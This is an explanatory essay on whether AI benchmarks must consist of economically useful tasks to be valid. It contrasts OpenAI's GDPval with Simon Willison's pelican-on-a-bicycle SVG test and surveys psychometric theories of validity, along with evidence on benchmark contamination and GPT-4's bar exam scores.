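# Does the validity of AI benchmarks depend on economic usefulness?

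## Two kinds of test and what validity means

Developers and buyers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks consist of work that professionals do for pay, and others consist of puzzles, games or odd requests that nobody would pay for. Researchers disagree about whether puzzles and odd requests can show that AI is progressing, and about how much a high score on professional tasks reveals about real work. Two prompts (written instructions from a user to a model) show how much the tests can differ.

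The first comes from GDPval, a benchmark that the AI company OpenAI published in September 2025. The model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, and a prospective client wants a price quote. According to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), the model receives the client's request and an Excel sheet of prices, has to search the web for the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet, and returns an Excel file. A professional from the same occupation then compares that file with one that a human expert made, without being told which is which. The grader rates the model's file as better than, as good as, or worse than the expert's, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Graders consider structure, style and layout as well as correctness. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias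 and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that each comparison takes over an hour on average. It also notes that graders may sometimes have guessed which file came from a model, since some models have a recognisable style.

The second prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, began giving it to models in October 2024. An SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file describes a picture in code. Its lines of text specify the position, size and colour of shapes such as circles and curves, and a web browser turns them into an image. A model that produces only text can therefore draw. It gets no reference picture or further instructions. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) explained that he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such file existed for a model to have seen in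 its training data.

Willison mostly judges the results by looking at them. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), he remarked that the Chinese model's drawing had the feet on the pedals and a good frame, but both legs on the same side of it. Because this method has no fixed scoring rule, it is more an informal test than a strict benchmark. He did use a rule once, for a talk called *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*. He had a cheap model pick the better drawing in each of 500 pairs and built a ranking from its choices, which cost 18 cents. Although the test is a joke, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) counts it among the most famous informal benchmarks in AI.

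GDPval is a professional-task benchmark, meaning that its tasks come from paid work or imitate it. The pelican is a non-work test, meaning that the task has little or no practical use in itself, though the skill behind it may be useful.

### From a score to a conclusion

People run both tests to learn about a broader property of the model, called a construct, rather than about that one quote or that one bird. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs, which no one can measure directly, with a person's height, which can be measured with a tape. Reasoning ability is a construct, and so is the ability to do an accountant's work. A tester can only choose tasks that seem to require the property and count successes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses the benchmark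 GSM8K as an example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. The idea comes from psychology, where personality testers also had no independent measure to check their tests against. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the AI benchmark articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Most articles defined the property they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

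Some tests have a criterion, which is an outcome outside the test that the score ought to predict. For the price quote, it might be the share of quotes that clients accept or the hours that a sales department saves. In *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's economists chose business use as the criterion. They compared gains on GDPval with growth in the use of OpenAI's most capable models and found that larger gains went with faster growth.

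A test also requires extrapolation from performance on its tasks to performance on the real tasks that someone cares about. This can fail even when the tasks look alike. A GDPval prompt contains everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure or what format to use. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse, chiefly because it struggled to work out the missing context. So a score from the full prompts overstates how well the same model would do for a manager who writes short emails, by an amount that depends on the manager.

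Validity therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from a score, so calling a benchmark valid is imprecise without saying for what. Bean and colleagues use the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many benchmark makers reuse. Contestants may not bring calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The same high score may be good evidence of skill at competition mathematics but poor evidence of accuracy with large, awkward numbers.

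The pelican test is a rougher example of the same thing. In December 2026 an executive of China Telecom's AI subsidiary responded to criticism of a botched video of the cycling pelican generated by its model Xing4.1-Preview. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explained in *中国电信高管回应大模型生成“鹈鹕骑车”视频翻车* (2026) that the test mainly probes a model's grasp of spatial relations and physical common sense. The executive gave a narrower explanation, saying that the model was still unstable at generating 3D animation and that the results were acceptable with good prompts or better software around the model. The failure could therefore reflect poor understanding or poor animation, and the video alone is not enough to tell which. Someone would have to vary the task, for instance by asking for a still picture or for another animal on another vehicle, and see whether the fault persisted.

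In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026), Willison takes a decent pelican drawing as confirmation that a model can write valid SVG and has a basic idea of geometry. He advises against using pelicans to compare models because the test does not measure the ability he thinks matters most today, which is operating software tools reliably over a long conversation.

### Three claims that a score may support

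When a developer announces a higher score, readers may take it as support for at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One is that the model is more capable in general, meaning that it does better across many kinds of task, including tasks that no test covers. A single result can hardly establish this. The usual evidence is that, across many tests, scores that should reflect the same ability rise and fall together.

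A narrower claim is that the model can do a particular kind of work, such as preparing quotes from price lists, to the standard of a competent account manager. Evidence for this has to come from a fair sample of such tasks, done under conditions like those of the job. General capability helps but does not guarantee success, because work has additional requirements. When Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5, black squares appeared in over half of the PDFs it produced, until they added instructions for checking the layout. A client would reject such a document even if its reasoning were sound. In the same tests, GPT-5 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on plain-text answers but worse on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs. A buyer who needs quotes in Excel learns more from these differences between formats than from any overall ranking.

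The third claim is that the model will create economic value, meaning that its users get more or better output for what they spend. This depends on the quality of the model's work, its price, the time needed to check its answers, the cost of the errors that go unnoticed, and whether firms adopt it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so they treat adoption and growth figures as lagging indicators. They offer GDPval as a way to see what models can do before the economic effects appear. On this view, the claim about work can be true well before the claim about value is.

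Their own arithmetic shows how wide the gap can be. A human professional needed 404 minutes on average for a task in the part of GDPval that OpenAI made public. GPT-5 finished about 90 times as fast. But an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's answer, and graders preferred GPT-5's version to the human's only 39% of the time. Suppose that a professional tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand whenever the model's version is not the better one. The expected time per task is then

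model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

which comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The speed-up is 1.12, where the raw comparison gave 90. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of its comparisons, the same procedure took longer than working without AI. The assumption is harsh on the models, since graders' most common verdict on GPT-5's losing answers was that they were acceptable though weaker than the human's, and nobody redoes acceptable work from scratch. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would pull the other way. Neither correction alters the main point: the saving depends heavily on checking and rework, which a score for quality does not include.

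Value can also come without general capability. A program that only fills in tax forms may save its users a lot of money, but no one would call it more generally capable than a model that can prove theorems.

### The dispute

Some people want benchmarks to consist of professional tasks because employers, workers and governments want to learn what AI can do in offices and hospitals. OpenAI argues that academic exams and coding contests often fall short of the tasks people handle in their everyday work. A test that copies those tasks requires less extrapolation. Outsiders can also understand a result like "experts judged the model's work at least as good as a professional's in half of the cases", whereas someone has to tell them what a better drawing of a pelican on a bicycle correlates with. Brand and Burnham criticize the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks for being too self-contained,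 but still expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. A model might get better at drawing pelicans for reasons that help nobody, and advocates of professional tasks think a field guided by such tests risks getting better at the wrong things.

Their opponents hold that a task can be a good measurement without being useful in itself. Nobody is paid to read an eye chart, but doing so tells an optician a good deal about a patient's eyesight. A test is valid if its scores track the property of interest, and only evidence can show that they do. An odd task may even have advantages. It is less likely to have appeared in the training data, so success is harder to attribute to memory. It can also be cheap to run and easy to grade, since a layperson can see that a drawing of a bicycle has no pedals, while only a lawyer may notice a flaw in a legal brief. Professional tasks, meanwhile,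 are altered before a model sees them. Benchmark designers remove confidential data, supply missing context and reduce the conversation with the client to a single instruction. On this view, such tasks only partly resemble real work, and a benchmark built from them needs evidence of validity like any other.

### Models without a single intended use

The disagreement would be easier to settle if AI models had one purpose. A spam filter has one, and a good test of it resembles that job by using a large sample of real email in which people have marked the unwanted messages. The models discussed here are general-purpose, trained and sold for an open-ended range of tasks. The same model may write a price quote and draw a pelican, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that users will try. Without a complete set of real tasks to sample from, the instruction to make the test resemble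 the use does not determine which test to build.

Even people who agree that a benchmark should consist of valuable work disagree about which work to include. GDPval is designed to reflect the American economy, with 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to base a general-purpose benchmark on shares of GDP. It predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few fields where the most capable models bring the greatest returns. Its own benchmark includes chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. A model that improved only at the work of real estate brokers, which GDPval tests, would therefore score higher on GDPval but not on the GDPx benchmark, although both are meant to measure economically valuable ability.

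A tester can sample as many uses as possible and argue about how much each should weigh, or look for tasks that reveal an underlying ability that many uses draw on. The first approach favours professional tasks, while the second also allows strange ones if someone can show how they connect to those uses. Uses also change while the tests stay fixed. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (2026), Willison describes how a model wrote an SVG poster for a parrot conservation project. He now prefers pictures made from code for diagrams, posters and game assets because a user can edit every part of them. When he first asked for a pelican two years earlier, the best models were producing lopsided ovals on wheels, and anyone building a benchmark of paid tasks at that time would have had little reason to include drawing in code.

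## What theories of validity say about usefulness

Employers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. They wanted to know who would do a job well, and they often tested applicants on tasks unrelated to the job. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when such tests are valid, and AI researchers now borrow from four of their accounts. The accounts disagree about whether the use of a score is part of its validity, and therefore about where usefulness matters.

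### Odd tasks and networks of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sorts tests by what the tester cares about. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks cares about something the score may predict, not about their skill with blocks, and he can check the prediction by comparing scores with later results. The pelican prompt resembles this kind of test. In a work sample, which GDPval resembles, the behaviour in the test may itself be what the employer wants. In that case, the tester defines the whole set of relevant tasks and samples from it systematically.

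Neither method is enough when the tester wants to measure an underlying quality that no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for this case. The tester sets out a theory of the quality as a network of laws, called a nomological network, that links the quality to other qualities and to things people can observe. The tester then uses the network to make predictions about the scores. If the predictions keep failing, the tester has to give up the claim that the test measures the quality.

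They illustrated the procedure with an imaginary test X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) That result is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In further studies, X has correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or vocational aims. A test of ambition should correlate with vocational aims, so the near-zero correlation helps rule out that explanation.

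This procedure does not require a useful task, or even one that looks like the quality being measured. In another of their examples, a researcher builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and a test of similarities correlate with one another. Reaction time, the bisection of lines and a test of touch do not correlate with anything, so the researcher drops them and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a test of arranging blocks, with instructions in mime, correlates strongly with the first four, and the researcher has to revise the theory. Arranging blocks and reaction time look equally remote from intelligence, and only the correlations distinguished them. Likewise, the pelican prompt may or may not correlate with other benchmarks.

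People can come to trust a measure more than the judgement they first checked it against. They first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch, were the same for different observers, and made melting points more regular. By the time physicists explained why mercury expands with heat, nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. AI benchmarks have a weaker basis, since no theory of model ability is nearly as exact as the physics of heat, but the example shows why a practical outcome need not be the final authority. Business use, which OpenAI's economists chose as their criterion, depends on price and salesmanship as well as on what a model can do. If a test and sales figures disagree about which of two models is more capable, the test may be the better guide.

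Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to report how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid or invalid, and they sketched a way to estimate this. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is irrelevant to creativity, so at most 84% reflects creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on that share. The true share seems to lie between 36% and 84%, and only more studies could narrow the range. AI researchers now make more elaborate estimates from the scores of many models.

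Usefulness can still matter to validity if it is part of what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl describe two people who disagree about a test of aggressiveness because one means open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence convinces the second person that the test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Some of the dispute about pelicans is probably also a disagreement about meaning. People who use "capable" to mean able to do valuable work will want evidence that puzzle scores are related to performance on paid tasks before they accept any puzzle as a measure, while people who mean able to solve unfamiliar problems will treat paid tasks as one source of evidence among many. Both groups would still expect a more capable model to do somewhat better at paid work, so both should worry if a puzzle score climbed for years while performance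 at work did not improve.

### Causes instead of correlations

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. Neither condition involves usefulness. If models differ in spatial understanding, and these differences cause some models to draw better pelicans, then the drawings are a valid measure of spatial understanding even if nobody wants them.

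Broad claims are harder to support under this definition, because a pattern of correlations does not establish that general capability is a real attribute of a model rather than a convenient summary of many scores. A benchmark score may help to predict economic value, but by this definition it cannot measure that value. If a developer halves the price of a model, its value to a firm rises while its benchmark scores stay the same. This applies to both GDPval and the pelican benchmark. GDPval could still be a valid measure of the quality of a model's work, provided that differences in quality cause the graders' verdicts.

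The education researcher Lorrie Shepard objects that scores usually have more than one cause. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) gives the example of an intelligence test on which people also do better if they have practised similar questions. Intelligence causes some of the variation in scores, but most people would dispute that the test is valid. A developer who trained a model on thousands of pelican drawings would create the same problem, since the model's score would reflect both spatial understanding and practice. In a passage that Shepard quotes, Borsboom and colleagues grant that calling a test valid in their sense does not imply that it predicts adequately or is free from bias. A manager choosing an AI model because of its score on a "valid" benchmark would probably assume both.

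### Where the use of a score comes in

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, instead widened the concept of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he held that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, not to a test by itself. His fullest account of this view, a 1989 handbook chapter, separates interpreting a score from using it, and considers the evidence for each and the consequences of each.

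| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance to the purpose and utility in the setting |
| Consequences | Construct validity, plus the value judgements that come with the interpretation | All of these, plus social consequences |

Messick applied "relevance" and "utility" to test scores rather than to the tasks that produce them. Relevance means that the scores bear on the purpose at hand, and utility means the benefits of testing compared with its costs. A task that nobody would pay for can therefore produce scores that are valuable to some people. For example, a developer who wants a quick sign that an update has damaged a model's ability to write code may get high utility from a drawing prompt that costs a few cents. A hospital choosing a model to write discharge letters would get almost none from the same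 prompt.

The value judgements in the table often come from names. Messick mentions intelligence, creativity and competence as constructs whose labels imply that having more is good, whether or not the test supports this. "GDPval" is another such label. It suggests contributions to national output, although the graders only compare files.

Messick described two ways in which scores can misrepresent a construct. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation. Scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. Difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge gives poor readers scores that are too low. A sight-reading exam gives a musician too high a score if she has already practised the piece, and a test that asks for an SVG pelican does the same for a model trained on many of them.

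Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on the claim being made. Messick points out that if the outcome requires reading as well as subject knowledge, the difficult prose is relevant to predicting it. Similarly, the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs would distort a measure of reasoning but must be counted in a measure of an account manager's work.

Realistic tasks can have both faults. Messick warned that the rich context of an "authentic" simulation contains clues that can help or hinder people for reasons unrelated to the skill. Testers can also set fewer tasks when each one is long, so they learn a lot about a few tasks and less about the whole field. A representative sample can mean either the tasks that people in an occupation do or the tasks that distinguish experts from the rest, and Messick expected these to be different. For example, an accountant may spend most of the week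 on routine entries while clients choose her for her judgement in rare cases.

### The dispute over consequences

The bottom row of Messick's table, on the consequences of testing, met with the most resistance. W. James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, agreed that testers should examine the consequences of their tests. But in "Consequential Validity: Right Concern-Wrong Concept" (1997), he argued that validity should concern the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores, and that adding consequences would only confuse the concept.

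A slide presentation on the website of NAGB, the board that sets policy for a national school assessment in the United States, gives a medical example. Suppose a new test detects a type of cancer very accurately, and many people who test positive kill themselves. The consequence is terrible, but the test is no less accurate. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), Cizek argues more generally that "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns. He proposes that testers treat validating a score's meaning and defending its use as separate jobs, with separate methods.

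Messick could have accepted most of the cancer example. He wrote that bad consequences do not by themselves make the use of a test invalid. They count against validity when they result from a fault in the measurement, but are a matter for social policy when they result from an accurate description. Suppose a bank dismisses its analysts because a model did well on a benchmark of analysts' tasks. If the model then does the work as well as its score implied, the dismissals raise questions about employment, not about the benchmark. If the work gets worse because the benchmark left out conversations with clients, the benchmark was too narrow, and the decline counts against its validity.

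Shepard's defence rests on what the public understands by "valid". Testing experts taught courts, officials and parents to rely on the word, and she thinks most of them take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. Adopting a narrower definition now would, in her view, be a bait and switch. Her main example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company lacked evidence that they related to job performance. According to the Court, Congress required tests to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

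This is a very strong argument for job-related evidence when a test is used to make decisions about jobs, but it doesn't show that tests with other purposes need such evidence. Shepard discusses a second case, *Larry P. v. Riles*, in which a California court stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for children with intellectual disabilities. She allows that the test might have been a valid measure of intelligence elsewhere, but it was not valid for deciding whether a child could benefit from ordinary lessons.

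The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "validity" covers. If a benchmark measures reasoning well but nobody knows whether it predicts job performance, Shepard would call it invalid for hiring decisions, while Popham and Cizek would say that its use for them lacks justification. In either case, a firm that wants to replace a worker with AI needs evidence that the benchmark predicts performance in that job.

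### One score and two conclusions

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offered a more practical procedure. The tester writes down every inference that leads from the test answers to the conclusion, and then judges how plausible each one is. Kane's approach distinguishes four inferences:

- Scoring goes from the answers to a score.
- Generalization goes from that score to the score one would expect on all tasks of the same type.
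- Extrapolation goes from tasks of that type to performance outside the test.
- Decision goes from expected performance to an action.

Ambitious conclusions tend to be more useful than modest ones, in Kane's view, but they also need more support.

Suppose a new model solves 82% of 200 logic puzzles, while its predecessor solved 70%. One reader concludes that the new model is more capable in general, and another that it can do a financial analyst's work.

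Both need the scoring to be sound. The answer key has to be correct, and the program that reads the answers must not reject a right solution because of its format. Both also need the lead to hold up on other puzzles of the same type. If the 200 puzzles are a random sample and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.042

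or about 4.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point lead then runs from about 4 to 20 points. The new model is very probably better at these puzzles, though it is unclear by how much. Since both models attempted the same 200 puzzles, comparing them puzzle by puzzle would usually give a more precise answer.

The two conclusions need different evidence when they extrapolate from the puzzles to other tasks. Supporting "more capable" requires showing that models which do well on these puzzles also tend to do well on quite different tasks, such as translating or programming, and that the new model had not memorised the puzzles. Results on paid tasks can be part of this evidence, but they carry no special weight.

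To support the claim that a model "can do an analyst's work", someone has to find out what analysts do, test the model on a fair sample of that work, with the incomplete instructions and untidy files of a real office, and decide what standard is acceptable. This is the inference that requires evidence about jobs. Even a strong correlation between performance on puzzles and on analysts' tasks would not replace that evidence, because it would help show which model is better, not whether either is good enough. A new model could be a better analyst than its predecessor and still make mistakes that no bank would tolerate.

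The decisions need further evidence. A laboratory deciding which model to develop further has to know that using this score leads to better choices than using the alternatives. A bank has to know about prices, supervision and liability. Kane stresses that evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use that depends on it, and that rejecting the use does not necessarily refute the interpretation. If the bank abandons its trial because nobody had time to check the model's spreadsheets, the puzzles may still have ranked the two models correctly.

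If the test used 200 tasks from analysts' work instead of the puzzles, the tester would need much less additional evidence to conclude that the model "can do an analyst's work", but would still have to show that the tasks and conditions match the job. Concluding that the new model is "more capable" would take no less evidence than before. A developer might have trained it heavily on spreadsheets, so someone would have to check whether it had also improved at anything else.

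### Claims about general ability

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no benchmark can support the broader conclusion. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. He walks through rooms with oddly chosen categories until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

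Raji and her colleagues were writing about benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers had come to treat high scores on them as milestones on the way to general visual or linguistic ability. But particular people put each benchmark together, for particular reasons and from the material they had. A benchmark can represent general ability only if someone has defined what that ability includes, and nobody can list all of it. Adding tasks does not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose them. Raji and her colleagues recommended testing for specific tasks in specific contexts instead.

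The argument is convincing against the claim that a benchmark covers general ability. It also applies to benchmarks of professional tasks, since GDPval's 44 occupations are a selection too, and much of what people want from AI is not paid work. The argument is weaker against the claim that a benchmark indicates general ability. Cronbach and Meehl devised construct validation for cases where no accepted set of tasks defines the quality being measured, and a thermometer can be trusted without being tested on every hot object. A finite benchmark could likewise be a good indicator if its scores kept predicting results on tasks outside it. Raji and her colleagues are right, though, that such predictions would always be less secure for kinds of task that nobody had tried yet.

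In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend judging validity one claim at a time. They object to discarding a benchmark for failing to capture something as broad as reasoning, since its scores may still support a narrower claim. In their example, a model accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One might make the narrower claim that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or the broader claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

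To decide how much evidence a claim needs, Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether it concerns something directly observable, such as accuracy on the textbook's questions, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the test measured that property or a different one. Finally, they ask whether the inference goes directly from the test to the claim or passes through a construct, as it would if one argued that olympiad results show mathematical reasoning and that mathematical reasoning leads to success with the textbook. The claim about the textbook requires a smaller inference, and a tester in doubt could check it by giving the model the textbook's questions, whereas no single set of questions could settle the claim about expert reasoning.

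For large leaps, Salaudeen and colleagues look at five forms of validity:

- Content validity concerns whether the test covers the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity concerns whether the scores agree with an accepted outside standard or predict later results.
- Construct validity concerns whether the test captures all of the construct and nothing else.
- External validity concerns whether the result holds in other settings.
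- Consequential validity concerns the effects of interpreting and using the scores, such as a narrowing of research towards olympiad problems.

Economic usefulness matters in this scheme when the claim is about it. A benchmark meant to show that a model can prepare price quotes, for example, should have it prepare quotes. Other claims concern properties that no customer would want to buy. Salaudeen and colleagues mention Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by the systemic risk they pose. A benchmark for that purpose has to track danger, whether or not anyone would pay for its tasks.

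### What benchmark makers do and what reviewers recommend

Much AI research falls short of any of these standards. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model then screened out papers that did not fit, for instance because they presented no benchmark results, leaving 522. The 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. They recorded how each paper defined the construct, chose the tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions. Many of these entries required judgement. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

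Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question. About 41% included tasks that researchers had invented, and 28.5% included only such tasks. In one of these, models read fictional conversations and answered questions about what the characters believed. Tests without direct practical use are therefore ordinary in academic AI research, and the pelican test is unusual mainly because it is informal.

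The papers often gave little evidence to support their benchmarks. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar constructs. About one in eight used tasks chosen solely because the data were easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most had nothing like the confidence interval for the puzzles above. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it does not show whether the makers of professional-task benchmarks are more careful.

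Bean and colleagues, who call the construct a "phenomenon", drew up eight recommendations with a checklist for each.

| Recommendation | Part of what it involves |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say what it includes and excludes, and measure its parts separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether other demands, such as a strict answer format, affect the scores |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample from a defined range of tasks, at random where possible |
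| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what changed and compare results with the original benchmark |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some tasks secret and check whether models may have seen the others |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report the number of tasks and the uncertainty of the scores |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures come from something other than the phenomenon |
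| Justify construct validity | Explain the choice of tasks and scoring, and the benchmark's relevance |

None of the first seven requires a benchmark to be useful. Someone could follow them with a drawing test by defining spatial understanding, checking separately that each model can write valid SVG, sampling animals and vehicles at random, and keeping some combinations secret. Using professional tasks doesn't make them easier to satisfy. For example, a benchmark maker who takes price quotes from whichever firm will share them is choosing tasks for convenience, even if the quotes are real.

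The eighth comes closest to requiring usefulness. Under its checklist, authors should justify the benchmark's relevance for the phenomenon "with real-world applications". Bean and colleagues reason that improving scores takes attention and resources, so authors should explain why a benchmark deserves them. Authors must therefore connect the ability with something outside the test, but they need not show that anyone would pay for the individual tasks. Bean and colleagues do not apply the requirement that way either. They judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, although there is no market for answers to grade-school word problems. They do have reservations, but none about whether the problems are useful. Exposure to the problems in training has probably raised scores over time, the benchmark's makers did not analyse errors, and claims that extend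 from mathematics problems to logical reasoning need more clarity.

They also don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, as long as its makers explain what they skipped. For the pelican benchmark, a reasonable answer to the eighth recommendation would be to name an application, such as technical diagrams, and test whether models that draw better pelicans also draw better diagrams.

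## The argument for testing AI on professional work

Although none of these theories requires a test to be useful, some AI researchers have argued for two decades that paid work is the best thing to test. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, made this case in his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs includes financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his proposal at length.

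Nilsson added that machines need only be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone has automated them. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he was partly thinking of jobs that disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. He also didn't want researchers to pass the test by writing a separate program for each occupation. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) quotes his call for general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs. For Nilsson, then, the variety of jobs mattered as evidence of general intelligence, more than their contribution to the economy.

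OpenAI's 2018 charter defines its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test, since the systems have to beat people instead of doing the job acceptably. Anyone who accepts this definition needs evidence of how systems perform at work before announcing AGI. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman restates the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI.

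The AI researcher Shunyu Yao gave a more urgent reason for changing the tests in *The Second Half* (2025). AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go, outscored most people on the bar exam and reached gold-medal standard at the international mathematics and informatics olympiads, but the world had hardly changed, at least judging by GDP. Yao called this the utility problem and blamed differences between tests and real settings. In a typical test, a model works alone from receiving a task to submitting an answer, whereas a customer service worker has to keep talking to the customer. Testers also treat tasks as independent and average the results. A model may therefore fix hundreds of faults in the same code without getting to know it, whereas a software engineer at Google gets better at the work as she becomes familiar with the code.

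People who favour professional tasks combine these ideas into an argument with four premises:

- Exam questions leave out much of what makes work difficult.
- A conclusion about work requires less extrapolation from a sample of that work than from an indirect sign of ability.
- Employers and governments need scores that they can interpret.
- Adoption and GDP figures arrive late, so direct tests of models can give earlier warning.

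### What exams leave out

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) that the score meant very little for the legal profession, since a lawyer's job does not consist of answering bar exam questions.

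One of their objections concerns contamination, where test questions or close copies were in the training data. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The model solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 could regularly solve those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

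OpenAI had screened its exams for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. This would miss a question that had appeared with different names and numbers. The bar exam was probably less affected than the others, because OpenAI's outside collaborators seem to have set a fresh one. But Narayanan and Kapoor think even fresh questions leave a problem, because bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's real tasks. Practice on old questions may therefore raise a model's exam score more than its ability at work.

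They also doubt that passing the bar exam shows the same thing about a model as about a person. People need some depth of reasoning to pass, and they use it later at work. A model that has read many similar questions may pass with much shallower reasoning. The exam also gives a lot of weight to knowledge of the law, which is a strength of language models, and little to practical skills, so it makes models look better at legal work than they are.

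Later analysis supports this. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers, and at the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, the people a client could hire, it was at the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that GPT-4 had struggled with the tasks that more closely resemble a lawyer's daily work. The essay figures are uncertain, though, because he found problems with how OpenAI had graded the essays.

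Some of the arguments against exams are weaker than they used to be. The olympiads that Yao mentions set new problems every year, so memorised solutions cannot explain a gold medal, and shallow reasoning probably cannot either. But exams still do not test whether a model can deal with a client who leaves out an important fact.

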